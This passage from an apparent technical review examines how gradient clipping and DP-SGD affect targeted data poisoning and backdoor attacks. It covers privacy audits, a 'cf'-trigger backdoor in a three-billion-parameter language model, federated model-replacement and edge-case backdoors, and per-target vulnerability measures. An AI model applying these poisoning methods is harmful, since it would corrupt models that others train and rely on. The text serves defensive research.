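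4. Put k identical copies in the training set, with k between 1 and 8.

On FashionMNIST, ClipBKD raised the privacy bound by an average factor of 3.84 over the ordinary backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, which re-trained only the last layers of a network, ClipBKD gave a bound above zero, but the ordinary backdoor never did.

They also varied the clipping norm and the noise separately, which few poisoning studies have done. The table gives the privacy bounds for two-layer networks with ordinary random initialization.

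| Data | Noise multiplier | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, two classes | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| FashionMNIST, two classes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Purchase-100 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Purchase-100 | 0 | 1.52 | 3.08 | 4.52 |

On the clothing pictures, removing the noise hardly changed the bound at C = 2, but lowering C from 2 to 0.5 without noise cut the bound from 0.79 to 0.10. All these models reached a training accuracy of 96–98%, so the low clipping norm did not stop them from learning the task. On the purchase records, the noise mattered much more, although lowering C without noise still helped.

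The random starting parameters probably account for much of this. When every clothing model started from the same parameters and training added no noise, the bound was 4.54 at all three clipping norms, so the test detected the clipped poisons every time. With random starts, the models already differ along the direction that ClipBKD uses, and clean data hardly move them along it. The differences therefore last until the end of training and make the small shift caused by clipped poisons difficult to detect. The purchase models trained for longer, at a higher learning rate and with a penalty on large parameters, all of which make the starting point matter less.

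This is mildly encouraging for a victim who trains from scratch, since random starting parameters require no extra work. But a low bound shows only that this particular test found little, and other attacks could still be strong.

ClipBKD also has a different goal from targeted poisoning. It tests how the model responds to the poison itself, so an attacker who used it to cause a misclassification would have to present that odd input later, much as in a backdoor attack. In a linear model, the poison changes a target's score by the length of its push on the weights times the target's component along the direction of the push. ClipBKD picks the direction in which ordinary inputs have almost no component. If the push is 0.2 and an ordinary target image has a component of 0.02, the score changes by only 0.004. The direction that makes the poison easiest to detect in the model is therefore nearly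 useless for flipping a typical target. An attacker with a target in mind has to compromise between a direction that the clean data barely affect and one that affects the target.

### Optimising through the clipping step

In *Detectability without Interference*, another privacy audit, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) optimised their examples through the clipping operation itself. They made 1,000 altered images, called canaries, included each one in a single training run with probability one half, and then guessed from the trained model's loss which ones it had trained on.

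Making good canaries is a two-level problem like the one a poisoner faces, because a canary's quality depends on the model trained on it. If a model trained with per-example clipping and no noise converges, the clipped gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Dagréou and colleagues use this condition to calculate how the converged model would shift if one pixel of a canary changed.

That calculation includes the clipping formula. When a canary's gradient is longer than C, changing a pixel affects the clipped gradient only if it changes the gradient's direction. Including the formula therefore steers the optimiser towards changing the direction, when it might otherwise waste steps on lengthening the gradient.

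One test of the method used a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, with true per-example clipping at C = 1 and an ε of 10. Taking clipping into account raised the average lower bound on ε from 0.72 to 0.98. The standard deviations over 15 runs were 0.41 and 0.38, so the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. If the runs were independent, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They weren't fully independent, because the 15 runs used only five sets of canaries.

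At an ε of 1, the average bound was 0.13 for the optimised canaries and 0.08 for randomly chosen images, both within one standard deviation of zero. Private training made a much larger difference than optimising the canaries did. Without private training or random alterations of the images, the auditor identified every included canary while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others. With DP-SGD at an ε of 10, the share identified fell to 9.4%, compared with 5% for random guessing. The DP-SGD runs always included noise, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall was due to clipping.

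The canaries would make poor poisons for a targeted attack. Dagréou and colleagues keep them from influencing one another because an auditor has to judge each one separately, but a targeted attacker wants hundreds of poisons that push the same prediction in the same direction.

The calculation used to make the canaries is a more serious concern than the canaries themselves, because an attacker could replace the auditor's goal with the loss on a chosen target. Making the canaries for CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours in the version without clipping, compared with 96 to 120 hours for an earlier method that differentiates through whole training runs. Targeted attacks have used easier problems in place of the two-level problem mainly because solving it took so much computation, and this may be becoming less of an obstacle.

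### Which gradients an image can produce

The theoretical limit on how far k poisons can push a model assumes that each can contribute any vector of length C. An attacker who poisons data has less freedom, because every gradient has to come from an actual image with a permitted label.

The restriction is severe in a logistic regression on raw pixels, where a poison's gradient points along the image itself and the label determines only its sign. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image is a vector of length about 28. Changing every value by the usual limit of 16/255 adds a vector of length at most 3.5, which can turn the image, and therefore the gradient, by about 7 degrees. The attacker is mostly limited to choosing among the gradient directions of the available photographs.

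Deep networks give the attacker more freedom, since a small change in the pixels can produce a large change in the features and therefore in the gradient. But the attacker can't always find an image with the exact features they want. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea had this problem when they adapted ClipBKD to a network with frozen early layers. They could calculate the ideal features for the poison, but in general no image produces them exactly. They instead used 10,000 steps of gradient descent to search for an image whose features were large along the low-variance directions and small along the others.

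Geiping and colleagues explain that without the pixel limit, gradient matching with one poison and one target becomes the problem of reconstructing an image from the direction of its gradient, which they had studied as a threat to privacy. The best possible poison is then the target itself with the wrong label. The pixel limit and the clean-label rule allow only approximations to this poison, and their quality depends on the starting images.

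The theoretical limit is still a correct upper bound, but it allows for gradients that perhaps no permitted image can produce. The gradient directions available to the attacker depend on the pixel limit, the labels and the network, and clipping does not restrict them.

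## Tests on language models and in federated learning

Most of the tests described so far used small image networks. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. AMULET is a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. Here they used it to measure how DP-SGD affects a backdoor.

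### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned the model to label sentences as positive or negative, using the 67,349 training sentences in SST-2, a standard dataset. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains small matrices added to its layers. To poison a sentence, they inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random place and gave the sentence the attacker's chosen label. The success rate is the share of test sentences containing "cf" that the model gave the attacker's label, averaged over five runs.

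| Poisons | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned examples, stopped it only about half the time with 673, and had almost no effect with 3,367. A model trained on clean data without a defence was right on 95.76% of test sentences, and private training lowered that accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and at most 7.6 at ε = 1.

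Waheed and colleagues connect this pattern with the group-privacy theorem of Ma and colleagues, under which protection weakens as poisons are added. The theorem matches the direction of the pattern but can't account for the protection at 67 poisons, which was far stronger than it guarantees. If a model makes the attacker's chosen error 1% of the time on clean data, the theorem puts no limit on the error rate once there are five poisons at ε = 1, or one poison at ε = 8.

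They also offer the more mechanical explanation that clipping and noise can suppress 67 poisons as outliers, but 3,367 poisons form a group whose gradients share a direction.

Every defended run used clipping and noise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The amount of noise may not have been critical, since success rates were close at ε = 1 and ε = 8 for every poison count, even though ε = 1 requires more noise. Clipping alone might have been enough, as it was when Xu, Wang and colleagues stopped a backdoor in the smaller language model BERT. A run with clipping but no noise would settle this.

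The lowest success rates are also a little suspicious. With 67 poisons and ε = 1, the model misclassified about 10% of ordinary test sentences, but it gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of the sentences with the trigger (presumably counting only those whose true label was the other one). If its errors had been evenly divided between the two labels, ordinary errors alone would have produced a rate near 10%. The private model may have been biased towards the other label, which would make any attack in this direction look weaker than it was. Repeating the attack with the labels swapped would test this.

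The experiment offers little evidence about a single poison. The smallest attack used six poisons and was unreliable even without a defence. It seems plausible that a defence that can suppress 67 poisons with a shared trigger would also weaken one poison aimed at one sentence, but nobody measured this. The defence also reduced accuracy. With 67 poisons and ε = 1, the private model misclassified about 50 more of the 872 test sentences than the clean, undefended model did, and a sentence someone wanted to protect could be among them.

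A second defence in the same study, ONION, uses another language model to find and delete words that are out of place. It kept the attack's success rate near 8% at every poison count and lowered accuracy by about two points. ONION worked better than DP-SGD against large backdoor attacks, but targeted poisoning has no trigger word to delete.

### Two analyses that seem to conflict

Waheed and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagree about DP-SGD as a defence against poisoning. In their summary, Hong and colleagues credit the benefit to clipping alone, while Jagielski and Oprea found that private models can be more vulnerable than undefended ones. But Jagielski and Oprea ran two experiments, and the one in which private models did worse did not use DP-SGD, which resolves much of the disagreement.

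Both experiments attacked one test input at a time. The attacker replaced five training examples with five copies of that input with the wrong label. The model was a logistic regression, trained in the main tests to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s.

To score a defence, they compared the model's loss on the target under three kinds of training. Write L₀ for the loss after ordinary training on clean data, L₁ for the loss after ordinary training on poisoned data, and L_D for the loss after defended training on poisoned data. The vulnerability score is

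V = (L_D − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A score of 0 means the defence fully undid the attack, 1 means it was no better than no defence, and anything above 1 means it made matters worse.

The first experiment used objective perturbation as the defence. This private training method adds a random linear term to the training loss and minimises the sum. It does not clip gradients or add noise at each step. Jagielski and Oprea chose it because it becomes ordinary training as ε grows, which isolates the effect of privacy. The second experiment used clipped SGD with the noise set to zero. The table gives the scores on the handwritten digits.

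| Defence | Accuracy | V, lower quartile | V, median | V, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 10.41 | 27.28 | 88.02 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 7.07 | 9.23 | 41.87 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
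| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

Objective perturbation left the typical target much worse off, and more so as privacy became stricter. Clipping had mixed effects, doing better than ordinary training for 45% of targets at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. These percentages are based on a small number of targets. The appendix gives 20 for both experiments, although the main text describes 100 for the first.

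V can be high even when the attack does not flip the target. Suppose the loss on a target is 0.01 after clean training, 0.03 after ordinary training on the poisoned data, and 0.30 after private training. Then V is 0.29 / 0.02 = 14.5. Yet a loss of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of 74% for the correct label, so all three models classify the target correctly. V is high because the private model is less confident, and because five poisons among thousands of examples barely raised the ordinary model's loss.

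The same effect may explain why the tightest cap did worst. Jagielski and Oprea scaled every input to length 1, so in this model an example's gradient is as long as the model's error on it, and never longer than 1. A mislabelled copy of a target that the model classifies confidently has a gradient of nearly 1. With C = 0.1, the five clipped copies together push the model at most about half as hard as one unclipped copy would, and with C = 0.05 about a quarter as hard. The poisons were therefore weakest at C = 0.05, where the median V was highest. The model's fit to the clean data got worse, however, since accuracy fell to 88%. Separating the effect of this worse fit from that of the poisons would also require the target's loss after clipped training on clean data.

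Ma and colleagues compared private models trained with and without poisons and found little difference. Jagielski and Oprea object that this comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to adopt private training, because a misclassification matters just as much if private training causes it as if poison does. To support this, they measured the damage done by one poison to each target and the share of private models that classified that target correctly. The two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.83 on the digits and −0.96 on a synthetic dataset), so the targets that were easiest to poison also tended to be the ones that private models most often misclassified.

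The two findings can both be true. Adding noise once to obtain privacy gave no protection and lowered confidence, while clipping without noise protected some targets. Hong and colleagues thought that both clipping and noise helped.

Of this section's experiments with language models or privacy methods, the clipping test is closest to the case of one poison and one target. It clips each example's gradient, adds no noise and attacks a single input. But it uses five mislabelled copies, whereas a clean-label attacker would need altered images. The model is also linear, and the test measures loss, which doesn't show how many targets changed label.

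### Capping a participant's whole update

Jagielski and Oprea expected the drawbacks they found to be larger in federated learning, where clipping applies to each user. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many people's devices. In each round, a central server sends the current model to randomly selected participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server then applies the average of these updates to the shared model.

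In federated learning, the server enforces a norm limit by applying the clipping formula to each client's whole update, with the limit M in place of C. The update results from training on all the client's examples. The server has to clip the whole update because it never sees individual gradients and can't trust a malicious client to clip them.

When M limits a client's whole update, adding poisons within that client doesn't raise the limit, because a hundred poisons are subject to the same M as one. An attacker who wants more influence needs more clients or more rounds. But M is much looser than a per-example cap. In the experiments in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), each client trained for five epochs on about 100 images, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1. Per-example clipping at C = 1 would have limited one image's direct contribution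 to the client's update to 5 · 0.1 · 1/20 = 0.025. The strictest limit they tried on a whole update was 3, which is 120 times as much.

Attackers in the federated learning literature usually control the client's training as well as its data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) popularised an attack called model replacement. If 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, averaging divides each update by 30. The attacker trains a corrupted model and multiplies its update by 30, so the averaged model ends up close to the corrupted one if the honest updates are small. In the paper's experiments, clipping updates and adding noise reduced the attack's success, but the backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it also seriously harmed the model's performance on its main task.

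Sun and colleagues were more optimistic in 2019. Their data were handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, and their attacker wanted the 7s of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, to be classified as 1s. They call this a backdoor, but it has no trigger, so it is closer to targeted poisoning with 300 targets. One malicious client took part in every round. It knew the limit, M, and to keep its update within M after the multiplication by 30, it could change the model by at most M/30 in its own training.

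With the limit M on update length set to 10 or 5, the attack still worked. With M = 3 it mostly failed, and accuracy on other digits barely fell because 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Adding a little Gaussian noise at M = 5 also weakened the attack. (The text gives the noise a variance of 0.025, but the plot labels 0.025 as the standard deviation.) Jagielski and Oprea find this extra benefit from noise puzzling and suggest that it might come from the small number of trials or from some effect of noise on the optimisation.

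Another early study, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), found that the benefit depended on the data. A limit of 10 cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without making the model less useful. With the same limit, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. Adding noise lowered two of these rates, from 62% to 57% and from 60% to 55%.

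### Rare inputs

A year after Sun and colleagues' result, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues showed in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that norm limits are much less effective when the attacker picks unusual inputs. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset doesn't contain, and labelled them "truck". For handwritten digits, they used 7s from old Swedish church records and labelled them "1". They call these attacks edge-case backdoors, though again there is no trigger. The attacker wants the model to mislabel a narrow group of natural inputs.

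In one of several versions of the attack, the attacker had full control of a client and kept its parameters within the permitted distance of the shared model throughout training. With a well-chosen distance, this version got past every defence tested. In a weaker version, the attacker could only change the client's data and had to train normally. This version also succeeded against norm limits of 2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on a set of tweets, with one malicious client taking part every ten rounds.

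Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker attacker gets past the limit by planting the error a little at a time. The limit applies to each update, not to their total. With ten clients of equal size in a round, a cap of 2 means one malicious update can move the model by at most 0.2, but fifty such updates can move it by 10. Honest clients would normally undo some of this movement in the rounds between malicious updates, and they did so when they held correctly labelled pictures of the same kind. When honest clients held half of these pictures, the attack was weaker but still fairly strong. If no honest client has such pictures, very little in the clean data counteracts the attack.

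On this account, Sun and colleagues' targets were easier to defend because honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers. The two studies also used different networks and training settings, so a limit of 2 in one isn't necessarily stricter than a limit of 3 in the other.

Wang and colleagues also prove a result about how small a harmful change can be. Suppose that there are t targets, and that altering each of them by a vector of length r would be enough to make the model misclassify it. Then some change to a single layer's weights, of size at most

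r · √t / s

makes the model misclassify all t unaltered targets and leaves its outputs on the other data as they were. Here s is the smallest singular value of the layer's internal values on all the inputs, which is small when the layer responds to different inputs in similar ways. The bound is lowest for a single target, and about 17 times higher for 300. This is some reason to worry about norm limits when the attacker has only one target in mind. But the proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are inputs, which few networks satisfy on a full training set, and it shows only that the harmful weights exist. Training on one poison might never reach them.

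Attackers can also exploit rare words in text. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that alters only the embeddings (the lists of numbers representing words) of rare trigger words. Norm limits loose enough to preserve clean performance disturbed the backdoor slightly during training, but the attack was nearly as successful in the end. Tighter limits weakened both the backdoor and performance on the main task.

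Defences can also reduce accuracy on rare inputs. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the shared model, accuracy fell more on the airline photographs than on ordinary test images. This resembles the correlation Jagielski and Oprea found, and it means an unusual target may be exposed to both the attack and the side effects of the defence.

### Federated tests since 2025

Norm limits are still a routine test for new federated attacks. *DOPA* (2025) tests a single-client attack against defences that include norm limits of 1.0 and 0.1. Comparing results across such papers is risky. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a common benchmark, because studies differed in the number of attackers, how often they took part, and how the data was divided. They also found programming errors. Most attacks added the trigger after the image had been normalised, whereas a real attacker would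 have to add it to the original image. Fixing a related bug in one published attack made that attack much less effective.

The standard attacker in Dao and colleagues' benchmark controls 10% of all clients, poisons 20 of every 64 examples they train on, and can change their learning rate and loss function. This is much more control than an attacker has by altering one example in an honest participant's data. A norm limit that stops the benchmark attacker would therefore probably stop a single poisoned example aimed at the same inputs under the same conditions. But if the benchmark attacker succeeds, a single poisoned example might still fail, because it can't shape the rest of the update.

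In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server is the attacker. It reconstructs training data from the updates that clients send and uses that data to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. When clients clipped their updates and added light noise, the reconstruction became less accurate, but the backdoor survived and the model became less useful. Clipping did not limit the poison, because the server added it after the honest clients had clipped their updates.

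## How much vulnerability differs between targets

Most of the success rates for targeted attacks, with or without clipping, are averages over many targets. An average of 50% could mean that the attack succeeds against each target in half the training runs, or that it always succeeds against half the targets and never against the rest. Anyone protecting a single input needs to know which of these is true.

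Xu, Lu and colleagues measured these differences in *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), which they revised and renamed *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* in 2026. They used gradient matching to push each of the first 100 plane images in CIFAR-10's test set towards each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. The attacked model was an undefended ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 40 epochs, with 1% of its training images poisoned. They repeated every attack on eight networks with different random starting parameters and counted a success only when the network gave the target the attacker's chosen label.

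The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the attacks succeeded all eight times, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time, meaning at most three times in eight. If all 900 attacks had had the same 79% chance, only about 15% would have succeeded every time, and about 1% would have succeeded three times or fewer. Chance therefore can't explain the spread. (Eight runs are too few to show that an attack always works, though. An attack with a true success rate of 69% would succeed eight times in a row about once in twenty tries.)

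### Predicting difficulty from clean training

Xu and colleagues propose three measures to help a defender identify vulnerable inputs without running thousands of attacks. The measures require only clean models or clean data.

The coarsest is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The defender trains M models on clean data from different random starting points and checks, after each of N epochs, whether the model labels the target correctly. With f_{m,n} for model m after epoch n, and y_t for the target's true label,

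EPA = (1/(M·N)) · Σ 1[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t]

The sum runs over all models and epochs, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. EPA is the share of checks in which a model classified the target correctly. For CIFAR-10, there were M = 100 models and N = 40 epochs, so each EPA comes from 4,000 checks. If every model misclassifies a target in the first four epochs and classifies it correctly in the other 36, its EPA is 0.9.

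EPA ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance takes that into account. Let θ_c be the parameters of a clean model and g the gradient of loss(x_t, y_adv; θ_c), which the target would contribute if it were in the training set with the attacker's label. The distance is

the smallest η > 0 for which f(x_t; θ_c − η · g) = y_adv

This is the learning rate at which a single gradient step on the mislabelled target would flip the model's prediction for it. A binary search finds it in about a second without training data, so anyone who has downloaded the finished model can compute it. Despite its name, it is a step size, not the distance the parameters move. That distance is η · ‖g‖, the learning rate times the gradient norm, and it is more useful for clipping because a defender can compare it with how far k clipped poisons can push the model.

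The third measure is a lower bound on the poison budget, which Xu and colleagues took from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. It asks how many poisons an attacker needs for training to settle at one particular set of parameters, here the altered model θ_p = θ_c − η · g. Write ḡ for the average gradient of the clean examples at θ_p, and K for the number of classes. Then

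poisons / clean examples ≥ (θ_p · ḡ) / W((K − 1)/e)

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero. W is Lambert's function, and W(x) is the number u that satisfies u · e^u = x. In a network, the product θ_p · ḡ covers only the last layer.

Two-class logistic regression shows where the bound comes from. Training can settle at θ_p only if the clean and poison gradients sum to zero there, so their dot products with θ_p must also sum to zero. If the model gives an example's label the score t, the example contributes −t/(1 + e^t) to this sum. No example can contribute less than about −0.28, so if the clean examples contribute 0.0028 each on average, the attacker needs at least one poison example for every hundred clean ones.

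The first version of the paper by Xu and colleagues has W(K − 1/e) in place of the expression that Lu and colleagues derived. With ten classes, this would make every bound about a third too low but wouldn't change the ranking of targets. More fundamentally, the bound applies only to θ_p. Other parameters may also flip the target, perhaps with fewer poisons, so the bound can help rank targets but provides no guarantee for any of them.

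With clipping, a poison can contribute no less than −C · ‖θ_p‖, so a small enough C tightens the limit on each poison. But clipping also changes ḡ, and the bound rises only if clipping reduces the clean examples' contribution by less than it reduces the poisons' contribution.

### Easy and hard targets

The test of EPA used the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. Each image was attacked towards all nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 runs. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA targets and 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA ones. For three pictures of cars, the success rate was 22% at an EPA of 0.9988, 90% at 0.6775 and 99% at 0.0275.

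Clean models label the third car correctly in fewer than 3% of checks, so it is hardly a fair target. For a later comparison, the researchers dropped 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and wrong label because the clean model already gave the target that label. The 72,000 runs include such pairs. Even if all of them involved low-EPA targets, spread evenly over the ten classes, leaving them out would lower the figure for planes only from 93.83% to about 92%.

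The transfer-learning experiments avoided this problem because they used only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision flipped 28.4% of the low-EPA targets and 1.2% of the high-EPA ones. Bullseye Polytope flipped 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively.

All these comparisons are between targets at opposite extremes. Among 200 planes chosen at random, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, compared with −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA can identify targets at the extremes, but it is a poor predictor of whether gradient matching will succeed on a typical plane.

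A target can be easy to poison even if a finished model classifies it confidently. In one comparison, clean models were 99.85% confident about the high-EPA planes and 99.99% confident about a lower-EPA group, yet attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second. The lower-EPA group included only planes with a confidence above 98%, so confidence could still be a rough guide over a whole test set.

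The other two measures, the poisoning distance and the budget bound, are meant for finer distinctions, such as which wrong label is easiest to reach. For ships, average success ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the label. Each measure ranked the easiest and hardest labels correctly in eight of the ten classes, and random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The differences were small compared with the variation between images.

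### Fewer poisons

With 500 poisons, gradient matching flips nearly every dog, so EPA has little left to predict. The gap between easy and hard targets opens as the budget shrinks:

| Poisons | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% |

In another test, with the ten easiest and ten hardest targets, the attack succeeded about as often on the hard targets as on the easy ones when it used 50 times as many poisons. It flipped the easy targets 70.0% of the time with 50 poisons and the hard ones 72.5% of the time with 2,500.

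These figures matter for clipping because it seems to work against many poisons mainly by increasing the number an attacker needs. Suppose clipping made each poison a tenth as effective, so that 500 poisons had the effect of 50. The average over both groups of dogs would fall from 98% to 46%, but the easy dogs would still flip two-thirds of the time. This is only a rough analogy, since clipping doesn't weaken every gradient equally.

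EPA failed to predict vulnerability on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The test used targets from one class and a poisoning budget of 0.05%, or 50 images. Low-EPA targets were the hardest to flip with gradient matching. The attack succeeded 25% of the time on low-EPA targets and 66% on high-EPA targets when the attacker wanted one wrong label, and 53% and 78% of the time for another. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because predictions during training are noisy with so few images per class. The way EPA counts errors may also contribute, since clean models can mislabel an image in dozens of ways, which gives it a low EPA, without tending to predict the label the attacker wants.

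### Which targets should count

In the 2026 version, Xu and colleagues judge attacks by the hardest targets because targets that almost any attack would flip inflate the average. A defence has to be judged by the easiest targets, since an attacker could use the same measures to find them.

An average success rate can hide how exposed the easiest targets are. In an invented example, 40 of 100 targets are easy to attack, 40 are medium and 20 are hard. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed under two imaginary defences.

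| Targets | No defence | Clipping | A defence that halves every rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| 40 medium | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| 20 hard | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Both defences halve the average vulnerability across targets, but clipping leaves the easy targets almost as exposed as before. The margin condition for linear classifiers gives some reason to expect this, because the targets with the narrowest margins are the last to benefit from a lower clipping threshold C.

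Averages have also hidden the most vulnerable examples in privacy research. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack identified 4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. They then measured each image separately over 20,000 trained models. At the same false alarm rate, the attack identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The average for the 500 most vulnerable images was 63%, so even an average over a vulnerable group can hide its worst cases.

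An extreme example is a "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person's record was in the training data. Its average privacy score improves as the dataset grows, even though that person never has any privacy.

### Counting the label changes an attack needs

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to compute exactly how much poisoning each target can withstand when the model is a linear classifier. Their attacker changes training labels and leaves the inputs alone, the reverse of clean-label poisoning. They define a target's robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels, including the changed ones, and gives the target the attacker's label.

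Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of changes is quick, but every known method for finding the smallest set can take impractically long on large datasets. The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete, in which the goal is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

1. Turn each point into a training example labelled −1, with its own feature.
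2. Turn each link into an example labelled +1 that has the features of both its endpoints and one extra feature.
3. Let the target have only the extra feature, and let the attacker want it labelled −1.

The extra feature then needs a negative weight. A link's example can stay positive only if one of its endpoints has a positive weight, so the attacker must change that endpoint's label. Changing the link's own label instead never reduces the number of changes needed, so the attack with the fewest label changes corresponds to the smallest vertex cover.

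The printed proof works only if the classifier has no constant term. If a constant is allowed, a classifier with a weight of 9 on every feature and a constant of −10 produces all the required labels without any changes. The theorem still holds, because adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled +1 prevents the constant from being negative, which repairs the proof.

The exact number is infeasible to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, find the minimum number of errors for each part, and add up the results. No classifier can make fewer errors on a part than that part's minimum, so the sum can't exceed the exact number. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train an ordinary classifier, and count the original labels it gets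 wrong.

On handwritten 0s and 4s, the upper bound on the number of label changes needed to alter a target's classification averaged 11 of 1,404 training labels. For one 0, two changes were enough to find a classifier that classified it as a 4. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 and the upper bound 2,542. The lower bound was zero for about 85% of the test points but above 500 for 5% of them, so vulnerability differs greatly between at least some targets.

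These numbers include labels that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway, so they don't measure how many changes an attack on a trained model needs. On one set of film reviews the upper bound averaged 1,758, while a rival method with access to the victim's model proposed only 67 changes on average, and these produced the wanted label 61% of the time. Training also may not find the classifier that mislabels the target. When Gupta and colleagues made the changes behind their upper bound on the census data and retrained, the target got the attacker's label only about a third of the time. Robustness in this sense doesn't depend on the training method, so clipping can't alter it. Clipping can only affect whether training arrives at a classifier that mislabels the target.

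### A test of clipping by target difficulty

The average success rates that Hong and colleagues report for clipping don't show whether the targets that still flipped were easy from the start, or how many poisons the others could withstand. An experiment that groups targets by difficulty could answer both questions:

1. Train a ResNet-18 with group normalisation on clean CIFAR-10 data, once without clipping and once at each of three clipping norms, with no noise. Adjust the learning rates and the number of epochs until all four versions fit the clean data equally well.
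2. Compute each test image's EPA, repeating the training for every version. Keep only images that the clean models classify correctly at the end, and choose 50 targets each from the bottom, middle and top of the range.
3. Pick one wrong label per target and make sets of 1, 5, 50, 125 and 500 poisons. For the clipped versions, build the clipping step into the attack.
4. Train eight networks for every combination and record how often the target gets the attacker's label. Train others without poison to see how often that happens anyway.

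There would be 24,000 poisoned runs, a third as many as in the EPA experiment, although per-example clipping makes each run slower. Matching the clean accuracy should be feasible, because Aerni and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to at least 88% accuracy with DP-SGD, using so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless.

They also warn that the most vulnerable examples can change with the defence, which is why step 2 computes EPA for clipped training too. An image that is easy to protect in an ordinary network might become an easy target when clipping weakens the influence of the few training images that resemble it. The bottom group should therefore include the lowest-EPA images from both kinds of training. The targets that flip most often also need a second set of runs, because some of them will have ranked highest by chance.

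The results would show how many poisons it takes to flip each target half the time, and how much clipping raises that number. Even if clipping raised the number fivefold for every target, it would protect some more than others. A target that needed 20 poisons without clipping would need 100 with it, still well within the usual budget of 500, while one that needed 400 would need 2,000.

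## Certificates: what can be proved for a trained model

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the prediction for a given target. Grouping targets by difficulty would show only how often a particular attack succeeds against them, and a better attack might do more damage. The margin condition provides a certificate for clipped linear classifiers, but a neural network needs one computed for that network and its training data.

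### What a certificate says

If gradient matching with 50 poisons fails to flip a target in eight training runs, the attacker might still have succeeded with other base images, more optimisation steps or a different method. A certificate for 50 poisons covers every possible set of 50, including ones that only a future attack would find. It holds only under its assumptions about how many examples the attacker may change, how much each may change, and how the victim trains.

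The practical methods are sound but incomplete. They never certify a prediction that an attack could change, but they may fail to certify a safe one, so a target without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. If a method certifies a target against 5 poisons and the best known attack needs 40, the smallest number that can change its prediction is from 6 to 40.

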